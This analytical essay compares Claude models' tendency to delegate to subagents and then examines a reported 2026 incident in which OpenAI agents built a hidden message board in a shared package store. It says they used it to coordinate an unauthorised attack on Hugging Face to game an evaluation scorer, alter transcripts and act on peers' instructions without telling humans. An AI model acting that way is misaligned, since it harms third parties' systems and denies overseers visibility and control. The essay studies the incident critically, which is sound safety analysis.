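| Opus 4.8 | Tends to start fewer by default | Explain when subagents are desirable |
| Fable 5 | Starts parallel subagents more readily than earlier models | Use subagents frequently, with guidance on when to delegate |
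| Opus 5 | Delegates more readily than earlier models | Reserve subagents for large, independent tasks, or set a hard limit |

Anthropic is describing its own products here, and it gives no counts and doesn't explain how it made the comparisons. But it has little reason to invent a fault such as excessive delegation, and developers who follow its advice can check it against their own bills.

Models' tendency to delegate fell with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.6 at finding bugs and at long tasks, then rose again with Fable 5 and Opus 5. If growing capability alone drove delegation, the tendency should have risen steadily, so something else must also have changed, such as the training tasks or the rewards.

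The change in delegation may come mostly from a broader change in tool use. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. Starting a subagent is a tool call, so a model that makes fewer tool calls of every kind will probably start fewer subagents. Opus 4.8 also tends to favour reasoning over tool calls, but it uses tools substantially more when the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a task, is high. Anthropic raised the default effort in Claude Code when it released Opus 4.7, and the new default automatically applied to users who had never chosen a level. A user who noticed a change in delegation after that upgrade couldn't tell whether the new model or the higher effort setting had caused it.

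Giving a model a tool is also not enough to make the model use it. Anthropic recommends giving Fable 5 a tool that sends the user a message in the middle of a task, but warns that the model rarely calls it unless instructed to in the system prompt. Yet Fable 5 starts subagents more readily than its predecessors. This contrast suggests that Fable 5 learned something about subagents in particular, although the harnesses in which Anthropic saw it delegate may also have encouraged it to.

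Fable 5.1 often stops and waits for its subagents, even when developers let it carry on. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers to let the lead agent keep working while its subagents run, because this shortens coding tasks at similar quality and cost. The model's training may have used harnesses where the lead agent had to wait, as in the 2025 research system. It may also wait because its next step depends on a subagent's reply.

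### When the model and the harness change together

Comparisons between model versions are hard to interpret because companies often rewrite the harness for a new model. Anthropic removed more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding tests. Someone who compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 in Claude Code may therefore be comparing different instructions as well as different models.

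Instructions about delegation can also differ between products. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds a delegation instruction for Opus 5, but only when developers use its preset system prompt. Developers who write their own prompt have to add one themselves. So the same model could delegate much less in Claude Code than in another company's product.

Some users seem to have had the opposite of the problem Anthropic warns about. Aident's *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents*, a software vendor's troubleshooting guide, recommends telling Claude "I am requesting the Agent tool" and listing the cases in which to use it. It warns that a vague rule such as "delegate when useful" leaves the model to decide whether the user has asked for a subagent. That advice would make sense if Claude Code's added instruction told Opus 5 to wait for a request. But a vendor's advice is weak evidence of what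 the instruction contains, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's description of how the model behaves without the instruction.

Instructions written for an older model can also affect a newer one differently. Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. If a developer's previous model used its tools too little, the developer might have written that it must use them, and the same instruction might make the new model use them too much. Anthropic recommends milder wording in such cases.

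A similar effect has misled people about code review. Code review prompts often ask the model to report only serious problems. Opus 4.8 may follow that request more faithfully than earlier models did, so it can report fewer bugs even though it is better at finding them in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic calls this a likely harness effect rather than a loss of ability. An apparent tendency to delegate could arise in the same way, if a new model follows a recommendation to delegate that the old one mostly ignored.

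### Testing the model and the harness separately

An outsider can separate these influences by changing one at a time. The simplest way is to write a small harness, connect it to two models through their APIs, and give both the same tasks. One condition uses a plain description of the subagent tool, and the other adds a recommendation to use it. The effort setting, the budget and the other tools stay the same, and every attempt starts in a clean project with no saved memory.

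Suppose the tester runs 200 tasks in each condition and counts how often the agent starts at least one subagent. The numbers below are invented.

| | Plain description | Description that recommends delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 30% |
| Newer model | 20% | 70% |

The plain description is the fairest test of the model's own tendency. Given that description, the newer model delegates on 40 tasks and the older one on 10, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If there were only 20 tasks, the counts would be four and one, which would prove very little.

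The recommendation has a similar effect on both models when measured by the odds of delegating, p/(1−p), which rise about eightfold for the older model and about ninefold for the newer one. By this measure, the main difference between the models is how often they delegate without the recommendation. The increase in percentage points, 25 for the older model and 50 for the newer one, makes the newer model look twice as responsive to instructions, but such comparisons can be misleading when the starting rates differ. If the models had behaved alike under the plain description and differed only under the recommendation, the likelier explanation would be that the newer model follows instructions more closely.

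The test needs tasks that divide well, such as checking sixty companies, and tasks that don't, such as fixing one line of code. More delegation on only the first kind suggests better judgement, while more on both kinds suggests a general readiness to delegate. The tester should also check whether the agent uses what its subagents return.

Even if the tool's description is plain, the model can infer from the name "start_subagent" that someone expects it to have a use for subagents. But removing the tool would make the measured behaviour impossible.

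Anyone with access to Opus 5 can run a version of this test in Anthropic's own software by writing two custom system prompts that are identical except for a delegation instruction and counting the subagents under each. Comparing Claude Code's preset with a custom prompt would be less informative, because the preset contains much besides the delegation instruction.

Researchers can also test another company's model in the same harness, but the results are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Moonshot each used their own delegation tools in training, and a model might delegate less in an unfamiliar harness because the tool doesn't resemble the one it was trained with. Versions of one company's model are easier to compare, although they too may have been trained with different tools. Users of hosted products such as ChatGPT or Claude's Research feature can't replace the company's standing instructions,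 so they can test different requests but not different harnesses.

### What remains for the developer to disclose

If a new version of a model delegates more in the same harness with the same settings, the difference lies in the model. The cause could be deliberate training, incidental reinforcement, or training data with more examples of agents delegating, and an outsider could not tell which from this test.

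What Anthropic has published about Opus 5 doesn't show whether its delegation was trained, reinforced by accident, or emergent. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists coordination of subagents among the model's strengths, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the release, reports Anthropic's claim that the model is better at delegating without instructions. That sounds like something the company worked towards, but companies also advertise improvements they discover only in testing. The advice to limit subagents doesn't show that the behaviour was accidental, because deliberate training can produce too much delegation, as can an outcome reward that doesn't account for cost.

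Opus 4.6 may be an example of overshooting. It has a strong tendency to delegate, but Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that subagents improved its BrowseComp results by only 2.8 per cent over its best single-agent runs. Subagents may have helped it more on other tasks.

According to the same news article, Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on data generated by other models, but did not disclose its training data and methods in any detail. If some of that data came from agents with subagents, Opus 5 could have learned to delegate by imitation before RL began. Outsiders can't check this, but Anthropic could search the data for such examples, compare how often saved versions of the model delegated before and after RL, and see whether attempts that used subagents earned higher rewards. It presumably also knows whether it meant to reduce delegation after Opus 4.6 or found out afterwards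 that Opus 4.7 delegated less.

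## What did OpenAI's agents do in 2026 when they were meant to work alone?

From May to July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work separately left notes for one another, and the notes grew into a shared message board. By July, hundreds of agents were running joint projects on it, with coordinators, assignments and rules for stopping one another. The agents improvised this channel because, unlike the models in the delegation experiments, they had no official way to reach each other.

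OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of the busiest week, 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From the first note to the rebuilt board

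At 17:06 UTC on 12 May, an agent in a training run wrote what OpenAI counts as the first post: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its task depended on a protein database file it couldn't reach, and it reasoned that another agent might have a copy. It left the note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. The agents all used the same login, which let them leave files there.

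Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own. OpenAI doesn't report any answer to the first request. Another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file that day but searched the web, and it is unclear whether that agent had seen the note. By 26 May some agents were relying on information from the board. The first confirmed two-way message in OpenAI's list of events dates from 17 June, but that entry concerns a second copy of the store, so agents may have answered each other earlier on the first copy.

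*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June. The notes that earlier models had left were still in place, so the new model could benefit from them. It was apparently the internal model behind most of the July activity.

An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board in late May, and on 27 June staff traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and over the next two days OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance.

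Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were writing to each other again. OpenAI dates the first new message to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00. The two times probably refer to different boards, because the investigators also found a smaller board that was active about five hours earlier. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the smaller one. So agents set up at least two boards within a day, with none of the old messages to guide them.

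Some agents use message boards with their owners' approval. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has spaces where people can send their agents to work together through a shared board. OpenAI's agents had targeted the company in their largest joint project. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that they had cooperated, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

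### Who took part in July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is at most about 6 per cent of the agents. Many of the others may never have come across the board.

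The investigators sorted the posts from 7 to 13 July by their opening words and format:

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

About half of these posts shared information and only about 5 per cent were coordination, so most of the traffic was communication and much less was explicit delegation. The sorting is crude, though, because a message that began as a question could also delegate work.

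On 11 July agents on the board turned to attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Few seem to have needed an order. Of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons, according to an automated analysis whose labels the investigators didn't have time to check in detail.

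About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected for contact with the board as a whole, 122 (about 10 per cent) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more inclined to cooperate, because neither OpenAI nor the investigators published how many agents had been running on each model.

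At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. All eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Activity had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July.

### How the investigators traced the messages

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

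The original set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was far from complete. To find out what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI then searched for every transcript that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them and found a likely author for nearly all the rest.

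The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of it. Some transcripts end early, and restarts wiped parts of others. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. Some agents also used other channels, although OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory.

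Searching transcripts for the board's location finds only agents that encountered it. The collection is therefore good evidence of what participants did, but not of how readily an average OpenAI agent would look for others to work with. Measuring that would require comparable transcripts from agents that never found the board.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed their own trees of subagents. One of these agents mistakenly left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

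GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the events it was analysing. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. I would therefore trust individual messages that the investigators read themselves more than the automated counts, and trust unchecked summaries of long episodes least.

OpenAI had some control over what the investigators could publish. It could remove confidential details, including the sizes of agents' budgets, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. The investigators also couldn't test the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their remit didn't cover May or most of June, so OpenAI is the main source for how the board began.

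### A successor with a larger budget

The main board started with a post from an agent asking for ideas, because it had decided that its task couldn't be solved in the intended way. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. About ten hours later, on the morning of 9 July, another agent with the same task arrived. It appears in the report as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name.

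The newcomer, PHASEONE[big], had a much larger budget left. It asked for the full notes of the first agent, PHASEONE10841, and promised to give credit and collaborate. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that PHASEONE[big] could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, PHASEONE[big] decided to skip a check that PHASEONE10841 had already made.

This was a handover, since the first agent didn't ask for a particular result in return. Delegation began when PHASEONE[big] started dividing up the work. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. The published report substituted the words in brackets, so the agent may not have said "delegate", but its actions fit the description. By about 13:00 UTC that day it had sent 31 assignments, and it went on to send hundreds.

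One early assignment went to an agent with a small budget. It specified which part of the problem to take, listed areas to avoid because others were covering them, and included a request for a report, much like the briefs in Anthropic's research system. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from nearer 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators were running much of the attack. These estimates are rough because they combine two ways of identifying assignments. But even on PHASEONE[big]'s busiest day, other agents sent most of the assignments, so delegation on the board didn't depend on one unusual agent.

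Agents that accepted work from PHASEONE[big] often passed parts of it on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 17 to 48 per cent.

One project went through several layers of delegation. An agent called 49903 had proposed an experiment to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, but interest faded after a few attempts. PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and put two agents, and later a third, in charge of continuing the work. It told them to recruit volunteers that were about to run out of budget. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early the next day, an agent called URI23816B was recruited. With substantial technical help from about half a dozen others, it obtained part of the answer, which later agents used to plan further experiments.

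Unlike an orchestrator in a product, PHASEONE[big] could only ask other agents to do things. Those agents had their own tasks and budgets, and its messages carried no official authority. Agents rarely bargained explicitly, although one offered to help another in exchange for the same favour. The investigators didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work while doing none themselves.

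How much this organisation achieved is unclear. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached some milestones that a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. But by 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to get past the scorer, and the investigators couldn't determine how much of the coordination was a distraction. Much of the effort was unnecessary because the scorer in OpenAI's version didn't check the method behind each answer. The agents believed it would after reading the ExploitGym paper, and they passed this belief on to newcomers.

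### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents soon developed a common format for messages. A typical message began with its type, such as a question or an answer, then listed the sender, the recipient and where to reply. Other conventions took longer to spread.

Agent AIC71C created the first clear mailbox, a place for messages to one agent, at 21:13 UTC on 9 July. It announced the mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, agent 23619E found that the main list had too many entries and had the same idea. It apparently didn't know about the earlier attempt, because it reasoned that it would be introducing a new convention. A few minutes later, it tried to write to another agent's mailbox, which didn't exist yet.

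Unlike the first invention, this one spread, partly by imitation. The other agent began using 23619E's mailbox and later made its own. Several hours after that, another agent looked at a mailbox, decided to copy the convention, and eventually collected 124 entries in its own. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

To avoid damaging shared work, agents also marked some items as having an owner and used HOLD, STOP and VETO to pause or block an action. In one team, agent B owned a shared file that disappeared while B wasn't responding. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. D recalled that another agent had once waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

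In other cases the rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another discovered that someone had changed a shared project despite its HOLD and rushed to reverse the change before the wrong version ran. Forecasts caused trouble too. One agent predicted a wave of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the restarts came much later.

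Authority was also hard to verify because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began attaching digital signatures, which let readers check that messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

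### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could crash an agent or ruin its chance of passing its own task. On 9 July, agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to try one that might shut it down permanently. Agent 53927 agreed and promised to report the result, but its transcript ends right after the experiment, and no report came. Within ten minutes, other agents had decided the loss was permanent and were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

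Recruiters later looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in a test and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the group and decided to go ahead. The investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

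Many of these volunteers gave up less than it might seem, because they were nearly out of budget or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run early, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Others did small favours expecting nothing in return. One wrote in its reasoning that a contribution would help the board but not itself, and still made it.

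Not every agent accepted the risk. Agent 49903, which had proposed the experiment on the scorer, prepared its own ambitious version but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, having concluded that the risk to its task outweighed what anyone would learn.

### Agents that refused

Agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part after deciding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued with other parts of the attack.

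The veto system also prevented at least one action. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had the same handle as a leading participant in the attack.

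No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. One found a private key exposed in some logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

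## What explains the collaboration among OpenAI's agents?

OpenAI says that its models learned to work together in training with an official collaboration tool, that in rare cases the habit appeared on tasks where the tool was switched off, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened it. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has published little that would distinguish it from other explanations, and no outsider has checked any part of it. The agents' situation in July also mattered a great deal. Many of them were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, some had enough budget to keep trying for days, and they could all write to the same place.

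OpenAI hedges some parts of its claim and not others. In its technical report, it "believes" that the behaviour began as generalisation from the tool, but it states as fact that training then reinforced the behaviour. It adds that this "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident to the agents in July, which is a separate claim that what the models learned in training carried over to the evaluation. In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI repeats its belief about the origin but doesn't mention reinforcement of the communication, only that severe cases rose over a training run. The two documents don't contradict each other, but the only source for the claim about reinforcement is one sentence in the technical report.

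### The first notes

OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from past training runs and found that collaboration typically begins when an agent leaves a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent finds the note, infers that other agents are present and starts using the system to contact them. OpenAI illustrates the result with an invented message in which an agent gives its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

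In this sequence, the agent that writes the first note needn't intend to cooperate. The agent that finds it could treat the note as clutter and carry on alone, so its decision to reach out needs explaining. Generalisation is a sensible explanation, because an agent that has practised with a collaboration tool has learned that other agents exist, that they may know something useful and that asking them can help.

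The early dates partly fit. OpenAI's first record of an agent writing a file to the package store is from 20 April, and on 8 May an agent that couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet task left another file there as a by-product of trying to get online. But as far as OpenAI's account shows, the agent that posted the first request, on 12 May, wasn't replying to anything. It needed a missing file and considered leaving a note for others, "but likely no", so it seems to have thought the message was unlikely to work. It might have got the idea from training with the tool, or from the many web pages where people ask strangers for a file, since models learn from a lot of such text.

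If training with the tool caused the behaviour, models that had less of that training should improvise such channels less often. OpenAI reports the behaviour in "some" of its models, but doesn't say whether it looked for it in the others or how their training differed.

Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. OpenAI's tool can't have caused those, which suggests that it isn't necessary for this behavior. But the other companies may have trained their models with similar tools, so multi-agent training in general could still be the explanation.

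### Trust and favours

The agents' readiness to trust one another looks like a product of cooperative training. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't call for harming anyone's real infrastructure. Another agent then posted GO on the board with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

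When a model is trained with a collaboration tool, messages from other agents normally come from partners on the same task. Following them is usually right, so the model gets little practice in refusing. OpenAI concludes that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning" about whom they collaborate with, and is building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. But language models also tend to follow instructions they find in web pages and documents, so misplaced trust doesn't have to come from training with other agents.

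Reward doesn't explain the favours as easily. Rewarding an agent for its own result can reinforce reading and asking, but it gives the agent little reason to write notes that help only others. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared information and tools freely, with no clear benefit to their own task. This suggests that they learned the habit on tasks where they had a common goal, if OpenAI scored them jointly on those tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

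Self-interest was still strong. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. It found that only 21 wanted to help peers, strengthen the collective or return a favour. The labels are largely unchecked, and they describe why agents joined this one project, not why they posted in general.

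The agents also had an unusual common interest. A general way to get past the scorer would have worked for nearly all of them, whatever their task, so an agent that contributed to it might benefit later. Selfish and generous motives often led to the same action, so the agents' helpfulness is limited evidence about their training.

### What the training curves show

OpenAI measured the behaviour by running a monitor over the chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed relatively flat, while the rate of more significant cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the significant cases on an expanded vertical scale, so readers can't compare the slopes of the two curves by eye.

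The flat curve doesn't fit the simple explanation that reward made communication steadily more common. If attempts with any kind of contact had tended to score better, the total should have grown. But reward could have favoured useful contact over useless contact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 attempts involve unauthorised communication throughout the run. Early on, 95 of those contain only a stray note and 5 involve an exchange of data. By the end, 60 contain only a note and 40 involve an exchange. Exchanging data has become eight times as common with no change in the total. RL could produce this shift by strengthening exchanges that brought in answers and weakening notes that nobody answered.

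The same two curves could arise without any reward for communicating. Nobody cleared the package store until July, so agents late in the run may have looked at it no more often than early ones but found much more worth using. The mix of tasks may also have changed, attempts may have become longer, or agents may have begun to obtain more things worth passing on.

OpenAI has evidence for that last possibility. During a training run that contributed to the same model, it found that agents increasingly probed their environment beyond what the task allowed. An agent that probes more will find more shared systems and have more to tell other agents, so its messages can become more serious even if it is no more inclined to communicate.

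OpenAI also gives examples of this probing being rewarded. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway and copied it, which earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behavior. Another agent had to make a post show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent changed it using access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI says the model received positive reward in such cases. It gives no equivalent example for communication, in which one agent sends a message, another uses it and a higher score follows.

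The word "reinforced" is also ambiguous. If even one above-average attempt included a message to another agent, training reinforced that message a little, along with every other step in that attempt. In this sense OpenAI's statement is almost certainly true, but it explains very little. For reward to have made the behavior more common, attempts that used improvised channels must have scored better on average than other attempts at the same tasks. OpenAI presumably has the scores to check this, but neither of its August accounts includes the comparison.

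The monitor is a smaller worry. OpenAI tuned it with hindsight to catch more of the behaviours seen in the incident. That would raise the count at every stage, but it wouldn't create an upward trend if OpenAI applied the same monitor to the whole run. A false upward trend could appear if agents began to discuss their contacts more openly in their reasoning as the run went on. OpenAI's wider review also covered the agents' actions and final outputs, which should have reduced that risk if the curves include them.

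### Training while the board existed

The agents' collaboration in July may have a more direct explanation in the internal model's training. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on this model, which had trained while the earlier board existed. It could have learned during training that searching the package store leads to other agents with useful information. In July it would then have repeated something that had worked before in almost the same setting, without needing to generalise from the official tool.

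In that case, generalisation from the tool would mainly explain the earliest notes, whichever models left them. The board that grew from those notes then became part of the environment in which the internal model learned. OpenAI also trained the internal model specifically to improve multi-agent collaboration and persistence. So the model could have learned the habit in at least two ways, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

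The July agents can't have rebuilt the board simply by following notes from their predecessors, because OpenAI had erased the old messages. The model's learned tendencies and the situation were enough to start the board again.

The reasoning of PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, reads like a fresh discovery. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent found it could create entries in the store and ran several tests in the hope of finding information. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same store. It then reasoned that they might have the same or related tasks and that it could leave them messages. The published excerpts don't mention an earlier board, but that is weak evidence against a learned habit, because RL changes what a model tends to do without leaving it memories of its training attempts.

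Agents may have started boards only very rarely. The investigators know of two boards that agents started independently in the July runs, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the expected number of boards would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86 per cent. The tendency could have been stronger, because an agent that finds a board has no need to start one. But even a tendency this rare could have been enough to set off the events of July, and a test with 500 agents would probably miss it.

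Dozens of agents were posting within hours, so joining a board must have been much easier than starting one. An explanation of the collaboration therefore has to cover both why agents rarely started a board and why they commonly joined one that existed, and these may have different causes.

### Stuck agents with time to spare

The July evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of them, or 22 per cent, had not been solved by any of its models before the incident. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

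Many of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution of the intended kind. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The difference may arise because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent reached its answer, so a model could have received credit for an impossible task by taking an unintended route.

The 93 per cent figure is good evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, but it doesn't explain why they wrote to other agents instead of giving up or submitting a guess. OpenAI's models had already failed repeatedly at these 198 tasks. If impossible tasks and a shared store were enough to produce a message board, any older models that OpenAI ran under the same conditions should have made one too. OpenAI doesn't report whether any models from before May looked for other agents in this way.

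OpenAI also plotted participation in the board against reasoning effort, which determines how much text a model can write while it works. Participation rose with effort, and some of the agents had far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's products allow. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to come across the board, so participation could rise even if agents don't become more inclined to seek out others the longer they think. Suppose the chance of finding and joining the board is 0.1 per cent in every hundred steps, however long the agent has been running. About 1 per cent of agents that take 1,000 steps will then join, compared with about 9.5 per cent of those that take 10,000. OpenAI plotted the rate per agent, but a rate per step would help show whether the agents' inclination changes.

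Harder tasks also tend to take longer. An agent with an easy task finishes early, while one with an impossible task may still be running when the board gets busy. This probably explains some of the 47-fold difference.

The agents kept running partly because OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on a task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the task instructions also warned that an agent would fail if it used any vulnerability other than the intended one. This warning helped sustain the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would examine their methods, and many that already had the correct answer kept working for days.

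Once the board was running, agents had what OpenAI calls "powerful incentives to communicate". They could keep notes there, build on one another's discoveries and pool the computing budgets of separate runs. The agents responded to those incentives by reasoning about what would help them. An evaluation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so RL can explain only the tendencies the agents already had, not how a single message grew into tens of thousands within days.

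### How cooperation spread

OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. This happened quickly in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way in, and that the share then rose above 90 per cent. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

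Later agents also picked up habits from the board. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the digital signatures that earlier agents had introduced. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left in the package store. Notes left by agents on one model could therefore change what agents on another model did.

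Contagion explains much of what happened after the first message, but it can't explain the message itself. It also doesn't fully explain why some agents welcomed the message board. One agent that found it reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others stayed out, including one that called the scene "wild" and decided that it was looking at infrastructure hacking and should not take part. OpenAI doesn't report how many agents declined to take part after reading the board, which would be the most useful figure for judging how strongly it drew them in.

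Knowledge of human teamwork probably shaped how the agents cooperated. They set up mailboxes, assigned owners to shared files, allowed vetoes and signed important messages. People have long used all of these practices, in programming and elsewhere, and a model can learn about them from ordinary text. The agents probably didn't learn to sign messages from OpenAI's collaboration tool, since an official channel presumably identifies the sender. But earlier models were also trained on text about teamwork, so this knowledge doesn't explain why the boards appeared in 2026.

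Being copies of the same model, or of similar ones, also helped the agents. The first message on the main board was a request for ideas about a bug, with almost no context. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood such messages immediately, and suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already share much of the context.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's part shows

About a tenth of the agents in contact with the main board ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the internal model's particular training wasn't necessary for joining. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models in general to communicate through the collaboration tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol is presumably one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's participation is therefore consistent with a habit that began with training on the tool, but it is equally consistent with any capable agent reading a board full of useful advice when it is stuck.

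Outsiders can't say which model was more likely to reach the board, but the figures that Wijk and colleagues published allow a rough comparison of what happened afterwards:

| Model | Agents in contact with the board | Agents in the attack, approximate | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | 1,074 | 665 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 122 | 35 | 29% |

The attack figures are imprecise. They come from applying the investigators' estimates of 95 and 5 per cent to about 700 participants, drawn from a slightly larger set of transcripts than the 1,196 in the table. Even so, agents on the internal model seem to have been about twice as likely to join the attack once they had found the board.

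The gap is in the direction we would expect if the internal model's extra training in persistence and collaboration, or its exposure to the earlier board, mattered. But the two groups may have had different budgets or arrived at different times, and an agent that arrived after most of the others had stopped had less to join. Taking part in the attack also isn't the same as cooperating, since an agent could share its notes with others and still refuse to attack Hugging Face.

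### What outsiders have not checked

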